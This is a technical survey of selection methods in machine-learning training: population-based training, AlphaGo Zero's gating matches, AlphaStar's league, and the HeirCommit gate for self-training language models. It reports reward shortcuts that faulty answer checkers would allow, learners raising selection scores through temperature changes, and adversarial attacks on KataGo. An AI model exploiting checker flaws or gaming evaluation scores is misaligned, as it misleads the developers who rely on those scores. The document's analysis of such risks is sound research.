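PBT compares its members every few thousand steps, without knowing how they will do later, so it favors quick gains. The learning rate is the clearest example. A high rate moves the weights in large steps, which helps a network find a good region but keeps it from settling there. Lowering the rate lets it settle, and accuracy jumps almost at once. A member that lowers its rate early therefore wins the next comparison, and weaker members copy its low rate along with its weights. Soon the whole population is making small improvements to a mediocre solution.

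*Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Fifty workers trained the same image classifier, and PBT controlled only the learning rate. Every 2,400 steps, a little under two passes through the data, the bottom quarter of workers copied from the top quarter. A well-known hand-tuned schedule first lowers the learning rate after 30 passes, so a worker following it would have to stay out of the bottom quarter through about fifteen comparisons with workers that had already lowered theirs.

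Dalibard and Jaderberg then took the schedule that produced the best validation score and used it to train a new network from scratch. Networks trained on PBT's schedules averaged 71.7% test accuracy, compared with 76.6% for the hand-tuned schedule. Because the new networks inherited no weights from the PBT runs, the 4.9-point gap must come from the schedule.

Their remedy, FIRE PBT, scores some workers on how fast they can improve. It divides the population into groups arranged in a chain. The last group works like ordinary PBT and selects for current accuracy. Each earlier group has to produce networks that do well once they receive the next group's hyperparameters. Extra workers called evaluators carry out the test:

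1. An evaluator copies the weights of a network in an earlier group and the hyperparameters of the best member of the next group.
2. It trains with this combination and records the accuracy as it goes.
3. FIRE PBT compares this learning curve with those of other evaluators. Since they rarely start at the same accuracy, it finds the point where the lower curve first reaches the other's starting level, and compares the progress of both over the same number of steps from there.
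4. If the evaluator is improving significantly faster than the member whose hyperparameters it borrowed, that member copies the evaluator's weights.

Suppose a network with a high learning rate is at 60% accuracy, while another, whose rate was cut long ago, is at 66% and barely improving. Ordinary PBT would replace the first network. In FIRE PBT, an evaluator trains the first network's weights at the low rate, and if their accuracy quickly rises past 66%, they replace the second network's weights. Networks thus move from groups with high rates to groups with low ones, much as their rates would fall under a hand-tuned schedule.

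FIRE PBT's schedules reached 76.5%, matching the hand-tuned schedule to within the variation between runs. Even with 22 workers, it reached 76.0%, far ahead of ordinary PBT with 50. The method assumes that, of two networks with similar accuracy and settings, the one improving faster will end up better. That assumption seems reasonable for learning rates, but the evidence comes mainly from the paper that proposed the method. Doulazmi and colleagues left FIRE PBT out of their own comparison because it had no public code and the ImageNet experiment was too expensive to repeat.

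### Choosing the interval between comparisons

A simpler answer is to compare less often. Doulazmi and colleagues trained 32 simulated-robot agents under PBT, comparing them every million steps, and another 32 with no copying. The table gives the best agent's reward after 50 million steps and after a billion, with their own method in the last column.

| Task | Random search, 50 million | PBT, 50 million | Random search, 1 billion | PBT, 1 billion | Several intervals, 1 billion |
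|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

PBT was ahead of random search on three of the five tasks after 50 million steps but behind on four after a billion, so stopping the experiment early would have made PBT look like the better method. On Walker2D, PBT gained almost nothing from the last 950 million steps, while random search more than doubled its reward.

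Longer intervals reduced the problem, but the best length differed between tasks: 50 million steps for Humanoid and 25 million for HalfCheetah. Doulazmi and colleagues therefore ran four groups of eight agents, comparing agents every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps respectively, and let agents move between groups. When a faster group (one with more frequent comparisons) performed worse than a slower one, it copied the slower group's agents, including their hyperparameters. Slower groups copied only the weights from faster ones, so a learning rate that a faster group had cut too early couldn't spread to them. This combination had the highest reward on every task at both horizons.

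Some variants of PBT replace random hyperparameter changes with a statistical model that predicts which settings will bring the largest gain in the next interval. This can worsen PBT's focus on short-term gains. Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025), in *To be greedy, or not to be*, compared five variants and found that those with a statistical model tended to favor short-term gains more strongly. Their analysis shows that, given enough time, these variants approach the results of the greediest schedule rather than the best one. Improving the search does not help if the score it optimizes covers too short a period. None of the five was best in all conditions, since on some tasks quick gains also lead to good final results.

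*Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025), a later paper by the same three researchers, adjusts the interval during a run. The search begins with short intervals and restarts with longer ones whenever progress stalls. At each restart, half the population gets new random weights and the other half keeps its old weights, shrunk and mixed with noise. On average over eight tasks, this method matched or beat five earlier variants with a budget of only eight full training runs.

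### Population-Based Post-Training

Until recently, hardly anyone used PBT in the later stages of language-model training. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems and a program checks the answers. This training can collapse, with the model losing skills it had gained, and collapsed runs often don't recover.

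The main experiments used eight learners. On Enigmata, a collection of logic puzzles, each learner started from the same 4-billion-parameter model and trained on four graphics processors for 66 hours. The selector used 229 validation puzzles with two attempts at each. Another 998 puzzles were used only to report results. The baseline was eight independent runs on the same hardware.

The first change from the 2017 method is that the selector compares learners at equal running times. Comparing them after equal numbers of training steps would favour settings that make each step slower, such as more attempts per puzzle, and comparing their latest checkpoints would favour whichever learner had run longest. Each learner has a clock that counts its own running time. When a learner finishes an evaluation, the selector compares its checkpoint with the most recent one that each of the others had produced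 by the same clock time. A learner that copies another's weights keeps its own clock.

The second change makes replacement rarer. With eight learners, the best three always continue unchanged, and only the worst two are candidates for intervention. What happens to them depends on how far they trail the best score:

- If the gap is larger than both the standard deviation of the scores and 5% of the best score, the learner is replaced by a copy of a donor.
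- If the gap is smaller than that but exceeds both a tenth of the standard deviation and 2% of the best score, the learner keeps its weights and changes some hyperparameters.
- Otherwise it continues as before.

Suppose the scores are 76, 75.5, 75, 74.5, 74.5, 74, 73.5 and 70. Their standard deviation is about 1.7, so the 5% and 2% rules set the thresholds, which are 3.8 and 1.5 points. The learner at 73.5 trails the top score by 2.5 points and gets new settings, while the one at 70 trails by 6 and gets new weights.

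Donors come from a pool that contains the current top 30% and up to ten earlier checkpoints whose scores equal or exceed the current best. The selector picks a donor at random. The recipient copies the donor's weights, takes each hyperparameter either from the donor or from its own old settings with equal probability, and then changes some of them at random. The earlier checkpoints can come from any learner, including the recipient, so a learner that has collapsed can go back to one of its own checkpoints. However, a checkpoint that scored unusually well on the validation puzzles by luck also stays in the pool until the current best exceeds its score, whereas ageing evolution would have removed it. Drawing from up to 13 donors limits the damage any one of them can do.

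Both safeguards are there because the scores are very noisy. At 76% accuracy on 229 puzzles, a score has a standard error of 2 to 3 points, so a gap of 3.8 points between learners can arise partly by chance, even though they all answer the same puzzles.

### What selection gained

Xu and colleagues averaged each learner's test accuracy over the last fifth of training. They started once from settings they had tuned by hand in earlier trial runs and once from deliberately poor settings, including too high a learning rate. "Best" and "worst" in the table are the learners with the highest and lowest validation scores.

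| Starting settings and method | Average of eight | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned, independent runs | 75.40 | 78.00 | 73.03 |
| Tuned, selection without mutation | 77.73 | 77.76 | 77.54 |
| Tuned, full method | 77.59 | 78.12 | 77.03 |
| Poor, independent runs | 40.87 | 45.86 | 26.70 |
| Poor, selection without mutation | 70.07 | 70.47 | 69.68 |
| Poor, full method | 76.40 | 76.74 | 75.79 |

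When training started from tuned settings, the average score rose by 2.2 points and the worst learner's by 4, but the best learner's rose by only 0.12, which is far too little to detect with 998 puzzles. A developer normally releases one model, and picking the best of eight independent runs at the end would have produced an equally good one. The average rose mostly because weak learners copied strong ones, so it doesn't represent eight separate successes.

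The benefit is much greater when the initial settings are poor. Starting from poor settings, the full method averaged 76.40%, which is higher than the average of the independent runs with tuned settings and 1.6 points below the best of them. In this experiment, selection largely replaced the trial runs that people would otherwise need to find good settings.

Selection alone recovered 29 of the 35.5 points, even though all eight learners kept the same poor hyperparameters throughout. This is probably because the donor pool let a failing learner go back to a checkpoint from before the decline, whereas the independent runs improved at first and then deteriorated. The comparison is therefore somewhat unfair to the independent runs. Saving checkpoints and keeping the best one would have given a better result than 45.86%, which describes those runs after most of their decline.

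Results for the best learner were mixed on the other benchmarks. On Nemotron, a mixture of mathematics, programming and other tasks, its score rose from 56.8% to 62.0%. But the best of eight independent runs with the population's varied starting settings reached 60.0%, and when Xu and colleagues repeated the full method with a new random seed, its best learner reached 60.1%. Most of the best learner's gain could therefore have come from trying eight configurations and keeping the best one. The average across learners, however, was about 60% in both population runs and 46% in the varied independent runs.

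On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, the best learner's score rose from 78.5% to 86.9% on the normal test tasks but fell from 68.4% to 64.2% on the harder ones. In the population run, the learner with the lowest validation score did better on the harder tasks than the one with the highest. The selector had only 55 validation tasks, too few to reliably rank such similar learners.

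Doubling the population to 16 on Enigmata raised the highest test score from 79.4% to 81.0%, but it also doubled the compute. Each score is the highest that any learner reached in a single evaluation at any time, so a larger population has more chances to score high by luck.

### Good settings or good weights?

Xu and colleagues tested whether PBT is simply an elaborate way of finding good hyperparameters. They merged the final settings of the Nemotron population into one configuration, mostly by taking medians, and trained eight new independent learners with it from the start. These did better than the original independent runs but not as well as the population. Jaderberg and colleagues had found the same in a similar test on DeepMind Lab.

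Good settings therefore explain part of the gain. The rest could come from copying weights or from changing the settings over time, and this test can't separate the two. In the Enigmata run, the learning rate rose early and then fell, so a rate taken from the end of a run may be too low for the beginning. Training new networks from scratch with the whole schedule would be more informative. Dalibard and Jaderberg did this on ImageNet, and the new networks were about as accurate as those from the search, which suggests that the schedule produced nearly all of the gain in that case.

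Other controls suggest that the benefit comes from copying weights. On Nemotron, when trailing learners changed their settings but never copied another learner, the average was 52.2%, against 60.6% for the full method. On Enigmata with tuned settings, copying alone did as well as copying and changing settings together. Much of PBT's value in language-model training therefore seems to come from rescuing runs that go wrong.

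Learners could also adjust their evaluation temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are during the test. This could raise their selection score without their learning anything. In the run that started from poor settings, the typical temperature ended close to the lowest value allowed. When Xu and colleagues fixed the temperature on Nemotron, the average fell only to 58.6%, so temperature changes account for little of the advantage.

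Errors in the answer checker are more serious, because the same program supplies both the training reward and the selection score. Before the experiments, Xu and colleagues found that about half of the boards in one Enigmata puzzle family were unsolvable, so a model could score about 50% by always answering "no solution". In two other families, the checker accepted arithmetic operations that the rules forbid. If they had not corrected these faults, training would have rewarded these shortcuts, and selection would have copied the models that found them first.

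### Loss of diversity

Each time a weaker run copies a stronger one, one line of descent ends and another is extended. No new lines appear, so the number of lines can only fall. Jaderberg and colleagues traced the ancestry of their image generators and Atari agents and found that all the final members of each population descended from a single initial member.

The common ancestor wasn't necessarily exceptional. The image-generator experiment had 45 members and about 200 rounds of selection. By a standard formula from population genetics, truncation selection would have left one common ancestor after roughly 150 rounds on average even if the scores had been pure noise. Real differences in score speed this up.

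When the members of a population are closely related, selection has few real differences to act on. Doulazmi and colleagues distinguish two ways PBT gets stuck. In hyperparameter collapse, the whole population adopts settings such as a very low learning rate. In diversity collapse, repeated copying leaves only minor variations on one solution, which can happen even when the hyperparameters are fixed. For example, their simulated humanoid can cover some distance by running on one leg, and any change to that gait lowers the reward at first. Once every agent descends from a one-legged runner, none is likely to find a better way to run. One PBT run on this task stopped improving after 340 million of its 3 billion steps.

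Larger populations delay the loss of diversity. On Atari, PBT with 10 workers did worse than random search on two of four games, but with 80 workers it did better on all four. Language-model developers can rarely afford 80 runs, which is one reason Population-Based Post-Training sets a high threshold for replacing a run.

Selectors can also protect variety directly. *How evolutionary selection can train more capable self-driving cars* (Chen, 2019) describes how Waymo and DeepMind used PBT to train a network that detects pedestrians and cyclists. Evaluations every 15 minutes put "late-bloomers" at a disadvantage, so the engineers divided the population into niches whose members competed only with each other. They also tried giving a bonus to networks that differed from the rest. The resulting networks produced 24% fewer false detections than the hand-tuned version while still finding over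 99% of the people in the scene. The engineers used a confirmation set for the final check.

Waymo could reduce its two aims to one by setting a minimum for the share of people found and then reducing false detections. When nobody knows the right balance in advance, the selector can keep networks that strike a range of balances. *Multi-Objective Population Based Training* (Dushatskiy, Chebykin and colleagues, 2023) puts a network in the top group if no other network is better on one score and at least as good on the rest. Within that group, it favours networks whose scores are furthest from those already ranked. The bottom quarter of the population then copies from the top quarter as usual. This worked better than combining the scores into a single number. However, the method preserves variety only in the scores, so networks that strike very different balances may still share an ancestor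 and its weaknesses.

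## The AlphaGo Zero evaluator: promotion by match

In AlphaGo Zero, the winning network passed on the games it played, rather than its weights as in population-based training. The program learned Go by self-play, in which one network plays both sides and then trains on the records. It used no human games, so the quality of its training data depended on which network played. DeepMind chose that network with a gating match, but dropped this step in the successor program, AlphaZero, less than two months later. Since then, some developers of game-playing programs have used a gate and others have not.

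### How self-play produces training data

The network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Monte Carlo tree search then looks ahead by trying moves that the network rates highly and using the network to evaluate the positions they lead to. It returns more often to moves that turn out well. The share of the search that each move receives is usually a better guide to good play than the network's original probabilities. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that the program stores each position with those shares and the final result of the game. Training moves the network's probabilities towards the shares and its estimates towards the results.

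A stronger network therefore produces better targets for the next one, but errors can pass from one network to the next in the same way. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes a chess program whose early version searched less deeply in long endgames and left those positions out of training. The program then often failed to finish won games before the move limit, and the pipeline filled in the missing results with rough estimates. At the worst point, about 30% of games hit the limit and 36–38% of new training positions carried an estimated result. Training on these positions made the program even worse at finishing games. A design rule started this loop, but a bad network could start a similar one.

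### The 2017 rule

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) set out AlphaGo Zero's rule in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, published in *Nature*. Three processes ran in parallel:

1. Training updated the network continuously on the latest 500,000 self-play games and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps.
2. The evaluator played each checkpoint against the incumbent for 400 games. A checkpoint that won more than 55% became the new incumbent.
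3. The incumbent played 25,000 games against itself in each iteration, and these went into the training data.

Training continued after a checkpoint failed its match, and the next checkpoint played its match 1,000 steps later. The match decided only which network's games entered the training data, so a wrong decision did less damage than copying the wrong network does in population-based training.

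The matches also took fairly little extra computation. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run took 700,000 training steps and 4.9 million self-play games. Testing all 700 checkpoints would have taken 280,000 games, increasing the total number of games by about 6%.

### How often the gate is wrong

Suppose there are no draws and the games are independent. If the candidate and the current best player are equally strong, the candidate can expect 200 wins in 400 games, with a standard deviation of 10. It needs 221 to pass, just over two standard deviations more, so it passes about 2% of the time. A candidate that truly wins 55% of its games, a lead of about 35 Elo points, can expect 220 wins and passes only about half the time.

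KataGo, an open-source Go program, used a much lower bar than AlphaGo Zero. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2020) required a candidate to win at least 100 of 200 games. A lower bar makes it more likely that a weaker candidate is promoted, but less likely that a slightly stronger one is rejected.

| Candidate's true win rate | Elo lead | Passes AlphaGo Zero's gate | Passes KataGo's gate |
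|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | −35 | under 0.01% | 9% |
| 48% | −14 | 0.2% | 31% |
| 50% | 0 | 2% | 53% |
| 52% | 14 | 11% | 74% |
| 55% | 35 | 48% | 93% |
| 60% | 70 | 98% | over 99% |

AlphaGo Zero's gate almost never accepts a worse network, but it rejects most small improvements. KataGo's gate accepts a slightly worse network nearly a third of the time, but a candidate 100 points weaker would pass less than once in 10,000 matches. If strong programs repeatedly play nearly the same game, a match provides less information than its length suggests, and the real error rates are higher.

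Because training continues after a rejection, small gains can add up until a checkpoint passes. Suppose each checkpoint is 5 Elo points stronger than the one before. The first would have a 4% chance of passing AlphaGo Zero's gate, and the seventh would have a 48% chance. On average, a new network would pass after about five checkpoints, and until then an older, weaker network would generate the self-play games. Under KataGo's rule, the average wait would be between one and two checkpoints.

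KataGo's gate also used little compute. It ran on two graphics processors out of a maximum of 28, and it searched fewer positions per move in its test games than were searched in the self-play games that supplied the training targets. Each candidate was a weighted average of recent snapshots of the weights, which probably smoothed out some bad checkpoints before any match.

Another way to play fewer games is to stop once the result is clear. In *Improved Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum*, West, Maire and colleagues (2019) calculated a 95% confidence interval for the challenger's win rate as the match went on. The challenger took over as soon as the whole interval was above 50%. If the interval narrowed to 10 percentage points, which takes about 400 games, and the result was still unclear, the incumbent stayed. By their formula, six wins in a row at the start are enough for promotion.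 A challenger equal to the incumbent does this 1.6% of the time, and its total chance of promotion is higher because it has many later chances to pass by luck. West and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't give exactly 95% confidence, but they consider it precise enough for choosing a self-play network.

### AlphaZero without the gate

AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), removed the evaluation step. It keeps a single network, updates it continually and generates games with the latest weights, whether or not they are better than the previous ones. There can be a short delay before self-play receives new weights. In the version that *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) examines, this happened every 1,000 training steps.

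If a new network doesn't have to win a match before it generates training games, every small gain reaches the training data at once, and no machines are needed for test matches. However, a bad network could then add bad games to the data. AlphaGo Zero trained on its last 500,000 games, and each iteration produced 25,000, so one bad iteration would make up only 5% of the data, though that share would grow if the fault persisted.

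There is little measured evidence of the gate's effect. AlphaZero, which trained without the gate, beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. A player would do at least that well against an equal opponent about 3% of the time. However, AlphaZero also differed in other ways. It did not use the symmetry of the Go board to create extra training examples, and it used the same search settings for all the games it learned, without tuning them for Go. The match shows that a program can do very well without the gate, but not how much the gate had hindered AlphaGo Zero.

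*Hyper-Parameter Sweep on AlphaZero General* (Wang, Emmerich and colleagues, 2019) tested bars of 50%, 60% and 70% in 40-game matches, using a small program trained to play Othello on a 6×6 board. The 60% bar gave the highest Elo rating, and the 70% bar slowed learning. The slowdown makes sense, because a candidate with a true win rate of 60% would pass a 70% bar only about 13% of the time. The program also discarded rejected networks, so a high bar wasted more training than it did in AlphaGo Zero. Each setting was run only once, though, and no run omitted the gate.

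A gate does not have to make learning slow. KataGo used one and overtook ELF OpenGo, a reimplementation of AlphaZero by Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), with about a fiftieth of the computation. Wu tested several of KataGo's features by switching them off one at a time, but did not test the gate this way, so the gate may have helped or hurt a little.

Braun's program uses both approaches. It publishes new weights every 500 training steps without playing a match, and uses a gate only when a larger network is due to replace a smaller one. The larger network starts from random weights, so it could be far weaker than the player it replaces. The first version of this gate compared training losses to avoid having to play games. The larger network had trained for longer on the same stored positions and had a lower loss, so the gate promoted it, although it was about 270 Elo points weaker, a gap at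 which the weaker player scores about 17%. Braun replaced the rule with a match, and a candidate must now score at least 48% twice in a row.

Some faults can be caught without playing games. Braun also found that the software that prepares new weights for fast play could report success while badly changing the network's predictions. The pipeline now checks the prepared copy against the original on a set of real positions, which takes far less computation than a match.

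A gate therefore seems most useful when a candidate might be much worse than the incumbent, such as after a change in network size or a software fault. For routine updates, a low threshold like KataGo's provides most of the protection with little delay. A 55% threshold adds confidence that each promotion is a real improvement, but that confidence isn't necessary for self-play because the next match comes only 1,000 steps later.

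### Trained on score, gated on wins

The gate can use a different criterion from the training loss. In *Leela Zero Score*, Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) changed an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero so that it learned to predict the final margin in points on a 9×9 board and chose moves to maximise that margin. The gate did not use the margin and promoted a candidate if it won at least 55% of 400 games. The researchers hoped to produce a network that wins by maximising its score.

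The program learned to play sensibly but ended about 1,500 Elo points below SAI, which had trained on a comparable number of games. A strong amateur beat it in 14 games out of 15. In several of those games, the position was even and the program could have won narrowly, but it overreached for a larger margin and lost. A gate based on wins could not remove this habit because it could only choose among networks that had all learned to value points.

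Score is still useful as a supplement. KataGo's network predicts the winner, the final score and who will own each point on the board. Its search also gives some value to a larger margin, but a huge win is worth little more than a comfortable one. In a two-day test, removing the score and ownership predictions from training lowered KataGo's rating by 190 points.

Leela Zero Score improved less than its promotions suggested. The run tested about 700 candidates, one per training cycle, and promoted fewer than 60. If every candidate had been exactly as strong as the incumbent, about 18 would still have passed by luck. Ratings based only on the gating matches put one of the last networks at 4,720, while games against SAI networks of known strength put it at roughly 2,950. Pasqualini and colleagues point out that ratings from gating matches are biased upwards, as selection optimism predicts. Some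 of the gap may also arise because a network that beats the previous incumbent is not necessarily better against other opponents.

### When beating the predecessor is not progress

Three networks with different styles could form a cycle in which B wins 60% of its games against A, C wins 60% against B, and A wins 60% against C. If A is the incumbent, B has a 98% chance of passing AlphaGo Zero's gate. C then has the same chance against B, and a network that plays like A has the same chance against C. The log would record three promotions worth 70 Elo points each, even though the program would be no stronger than it was at the start.

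Strength in Go is not usually this cyclic, and programs trained by self-play have become much stronger against human players too. But a match against a predecessor tests a candidate only on the kinds of positions the two reach. Both networks come from the same line of training and often share weaknesses. If neither can exploit a weakness, that weakness doesn't affect the result.

Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported such a weakness in KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). They kept a KataGo network fixed and trained another program solely to beat it. This adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings where KataGo plays far better than any human. It was not good at Go in general, and human amateurs could beat it. KataGo easily beats amateurs, so the three form a cycle.

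The adversary's most effective method is to get KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, and then surround the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late. The same method works against other top programs, and a skilled human player can learn it and win without a computer's help. The long series of gates KataGo had passed did not reveal the problem, because its earlier versions did not play this way.

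Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against the attack in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first added positions with the ring pattern to KataGo's training, the second alternated between training the defender and training new adversaries, and the third used a different network architecture. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring. Adding one known attacker to a gate would therefore help only against that attacker and ones like it.

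Testing against a broader set of opponents can reveal some cycles. QZero, the Go program in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026), plays its latest network against a pool of earlier ones and keeps a separate win rate for each. In the example with A, B and C, this would reveal the loss to an older network, which a match against only the predecessor misses. Testing against the pool would still miss a weakness that all its networks share.

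### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, trained some of its opponents specifically to find weaknesses. StarCraft has many strategies that beat one another in cycles, so playing only against the latest version is risky. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) describe the solution, called a league, in *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Twelve agents trained at the same time, four for each of the game's three races:

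- One main agent, which had to become strong against everyone.
- One main exploiter, which had to find weaknesses in the current main agents and did not need to play well otherwise.
- Two league exploiters, which looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league.

The league regularly saved frozen copies of its agents as future opponents. A copy of a main exploiter joined this pool when the exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of its games, or when it ran out of time. The exploiter then went back to its starting weights, which came from imitating human players, and trained to find another weakness. In AlphaGo Zero, a candidate that passed the gate replaced the incumbent, whereas in the league the copy became one more opponent that the main agents had to learn to beat, and the older opponents stayed.

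The main agents faced no gate. About a third of their games were ordinary self-play, and most of the rest were against frozen copies from the pool. The harder a copy was to beat, the more often the agent played it. If a main agent beats an opponent with probability x, that opponent can receive a weight of (1 − x)². If the agent beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64. The agent would then play 71% of these games against the hardest opponent and 1% against the easiest. If an old strategy starts to work again, it quickly returns to the training data.

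AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level with all three races and was rated above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. In smaller comparisons, Vinyals and colleagues found that plain self-play also produced a high Elo rating, but its agents were more likely to forget how to beat earlier versions of themselves. Selecting agents by Elo alone would have missed much of the league's benefit.

The league takes a lot of compute, since nine of its twelve agents existed to find weaknesses. It protects the main agents only against strategies that these nine exploiters discover. The exploiters started from human play and had limited time, so an attacker with a different starting point or a longer search could find a weakness they missed.

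## HeirCommit: testing an updated language model before keeping it

Like AlphaGo Zero, a self-evolving language model makes its own training data. It writes questions, answers them and trains on the answers, often without an answer key. Each update changes the model that produces the next round's data, so one bad update can harm every later round. Three such systems, R-Zero, Agent0 and Skill Self-Play, keep every update. *Selection Is Not Learning*, by Yang and colleagues, proposes a gate called HeirCommit, which keeps an updated model only if it beats the model it would replace on fresh questions.

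### Systems that keep every update

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of one language model. One, the Challenger, writes mathematics questions, and the other, the Solver, answers them.

1. The Challenger trains to write questions that divide the Solver. The Solver answers each question ten times, and the Challenger's reward is highest when half of the answers match the most common one. Near-copies of other questions earn less.
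2. The Challenger then writes 8,000 questions. R-Zero keeps those on which three to seven of the Solver's ten answers match the most common one, and treats that answer as correct.
3. The Solver trains on these questions, with a reward for each matching answer.
4. The updated Solver replaces the old one, and the next round begins.

The selector in step 2 chooses questions, not models. The other two systems work similarly. *Agent0* (Xia, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lets the solver run Python code and rewards the question writer for tasks that make the solver use it. *Skill Self-Play* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the question writer a library of skills, each with a program that checks whether a task is well formed.

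Keeping every update works for a while. With a 4-billion-parameter model, R-Zero's average on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6% to 49.1% in three rounds, then fell to 46.5% in the fourth. Between the first and fourth rounds, the share of correct labels dropped from 71% to 42%. But Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main cause of the decline, because a model with 0.6 billion parameters started to get worse when about 71% of its labels were correct, while the larger model was still improving at 49%.

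The questions also get worse. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the share of R-Zero's questions that made sense fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Among the fifth-round questions that passed the filter, the share was only 28%. This is probably because an ambiguous question splits the Solver's answers, just as a suitably difficult one does. After ten rounds, R-Zero was 11.6 points below the model it started from.

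A model can get worse during training even when a program checks its answers. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming problems. In one long run, its success rate rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. Shorter runs with several random seeds showed the same rise and fall.

### Why a suitable question can produce a bad update

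Part of the problem is that the test of a question's difficulty is noisy. Suppose a model gives two answers to a question equally often. In a sample of ten, the more common answer gets 6.2 votes on average, but in the next ten that same answer gets only 5 on average. Selection optimism therefore affects the choice of answers as well as the choice of models. Yang and colleagues measured the drop at 8.6 percentage points in Agent0 and 4.1 in R-Zero. When they had the models answer the chosen questions again, 52% of Agent0's questions and 42% of R-Zero's no longer fell within the intended range of difficulty.

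A task can look learnable and still not produce a useful update, which Yang and colleagues call the selection-to-update gap. They examined 96 updates from Skill Self-Play, all on tasks with verified answers, and measured the loss on correct answers to other questions. In 60 cases the loss did not fall, so training had not made those answers more likely.

They also prove that no rule based only on the model's answers before training can always close the gap. The same model could give the same answers to the same valid questions in two situations, but training on them could move the weights in opposite directions, raising performance elsewhere by 2 points in one situation and lowering it by 2 points in the other. Because the rule has the same information in both, it must accept the update with the same probability. Always accepting loses 2 points in the bad case, never accepting misses a 2-point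 gain in the good one, and deciding by coin toss is on average 1 point worse than the best choice in each.

This is a worst-case argument, and it doesn't cover rules that use the gradients. In practice, a model's answers may still give some hint of which questions will help, but training the model and then testing it is more direct. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (2026) uses such a test earlier in the loop by rewarding the question writer according to how much the student improves on a set of hard problems.

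### How the gate works

HeirCommit adds a decision at the end of each round.

1. Before training, set aside a confirmation set of questions and fix their answers.
2. Train the model as usual, then freeze it.
3. Have the updated model and the incumbent answer the same confirmation questions.
4. If the updated model scores higher, it becomes the incumbent. Otherwise, restore the old model, including the state of its optimiser and random-number generators.

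A tie counts as a rejection. The gate tests only one model per round, and the next round needs new questions. After a rejection, the next round starts again from the old weights, so the rejected model's training in that round is lost. In AlphaGo Zero, training continued from the rejected checkpoint.

*APE* (Marín, 2025) had already applied acceptance criteria to fine-tuning language models, and *SAGE* (2026) uses a statistical test to decide whether to accept changes to an agent's written skills. HeirCommit's contribution is to put an acceptance test inside a loop where the accepted weights also shape the next round's training data.

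### The audit of 64 updates per system

Yang and colleagues used HeirCommit to accept or reject 64 updates from each of the three systems. They then measured each update's effect on a separate set of questions, counting it as harmful if it raised the loss on correct answers. Their percentages correspond to the following counts.

| System | Harmful updates, of 64 | Accepted by HeirCommit | Harmful among accepted | Useful updates rejected |
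|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | 49 (77%) | 15 (23%) | 2 (13%) | 2 of 15 |
| Skill Self-Play | 37 (58%) | 25 (39%) | 4 (16%) | 6 of 27 |
| Agent0 | 30 (47%) | 33 (52%) | 5 (15%) | 6 of 34 |

Accepting the same number of updates at random would leave the share of harmful updates unchanged on average, so the 68–83% reduction comes from the test, not from accepting fewer updates. The test also kept most of the useful updates. But the counts are too small to rank the systems. With 2 harmful updates among 15, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 40%.

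An update that is "harmful" because it raises the loss does not necessarily make the model less accurate. R-Zero's updates raised the loss on average, yet its accuracy on mathematics benchmarks was higher after ten rounds than at the start in the same study. A model can assign less probability to the correct answers overall and still give them more often. The audit shows that the gate predicts changes in loss well, but this is weaker evidence that it predicts changes in ability.

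A test at the end of a round can also come too late. In Lin's experiments, performance typically began to collapse near step 17 of a 20-step round. HeirCommit could reject the collapsed model but would lose the better checkpoint from a few steps earlier. Lin instead carried the best checkpoint forward and shortened the next round accordingly. With the 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the final success rate from 11.8% to 22.2%, although only three runs used the rule. HeirCommit can also test checkpoints from the middle of a round if the developers choose in advance which ones to save.

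### What a confirmation set guarantees

Yang and colleagues' main theorem concerns one mistake, which is accepting an update that is no better than the incumbent. Suppose a selector tests K candidates on m questions, and accepts one only if its score exceeds the incumbent's by more than a margin β. Let σ describe how much the difference between two models' scores varies from question to question. The probability that any useless candidate clears the margin is at most

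K × exp(−mβ² / 2σ²)

If the selector instead picks its favourite and then tests only that one on m fresh questions, the bound is

exp(−mβ² / 2σ²)

The factor K disappears because the fresh questions had no part in choosing the favourite.

The table shows the bounds for ten candidates and a margin of 5 percentage points.

| Noise σ | Questions | Bound when reusing the screening questions | Bound with fresh questions |
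|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 6.7% | 0.67% |
| 1 | 1,000 | none | 29% |
| 1 | 4,000 | 6.7% | 0.67% |

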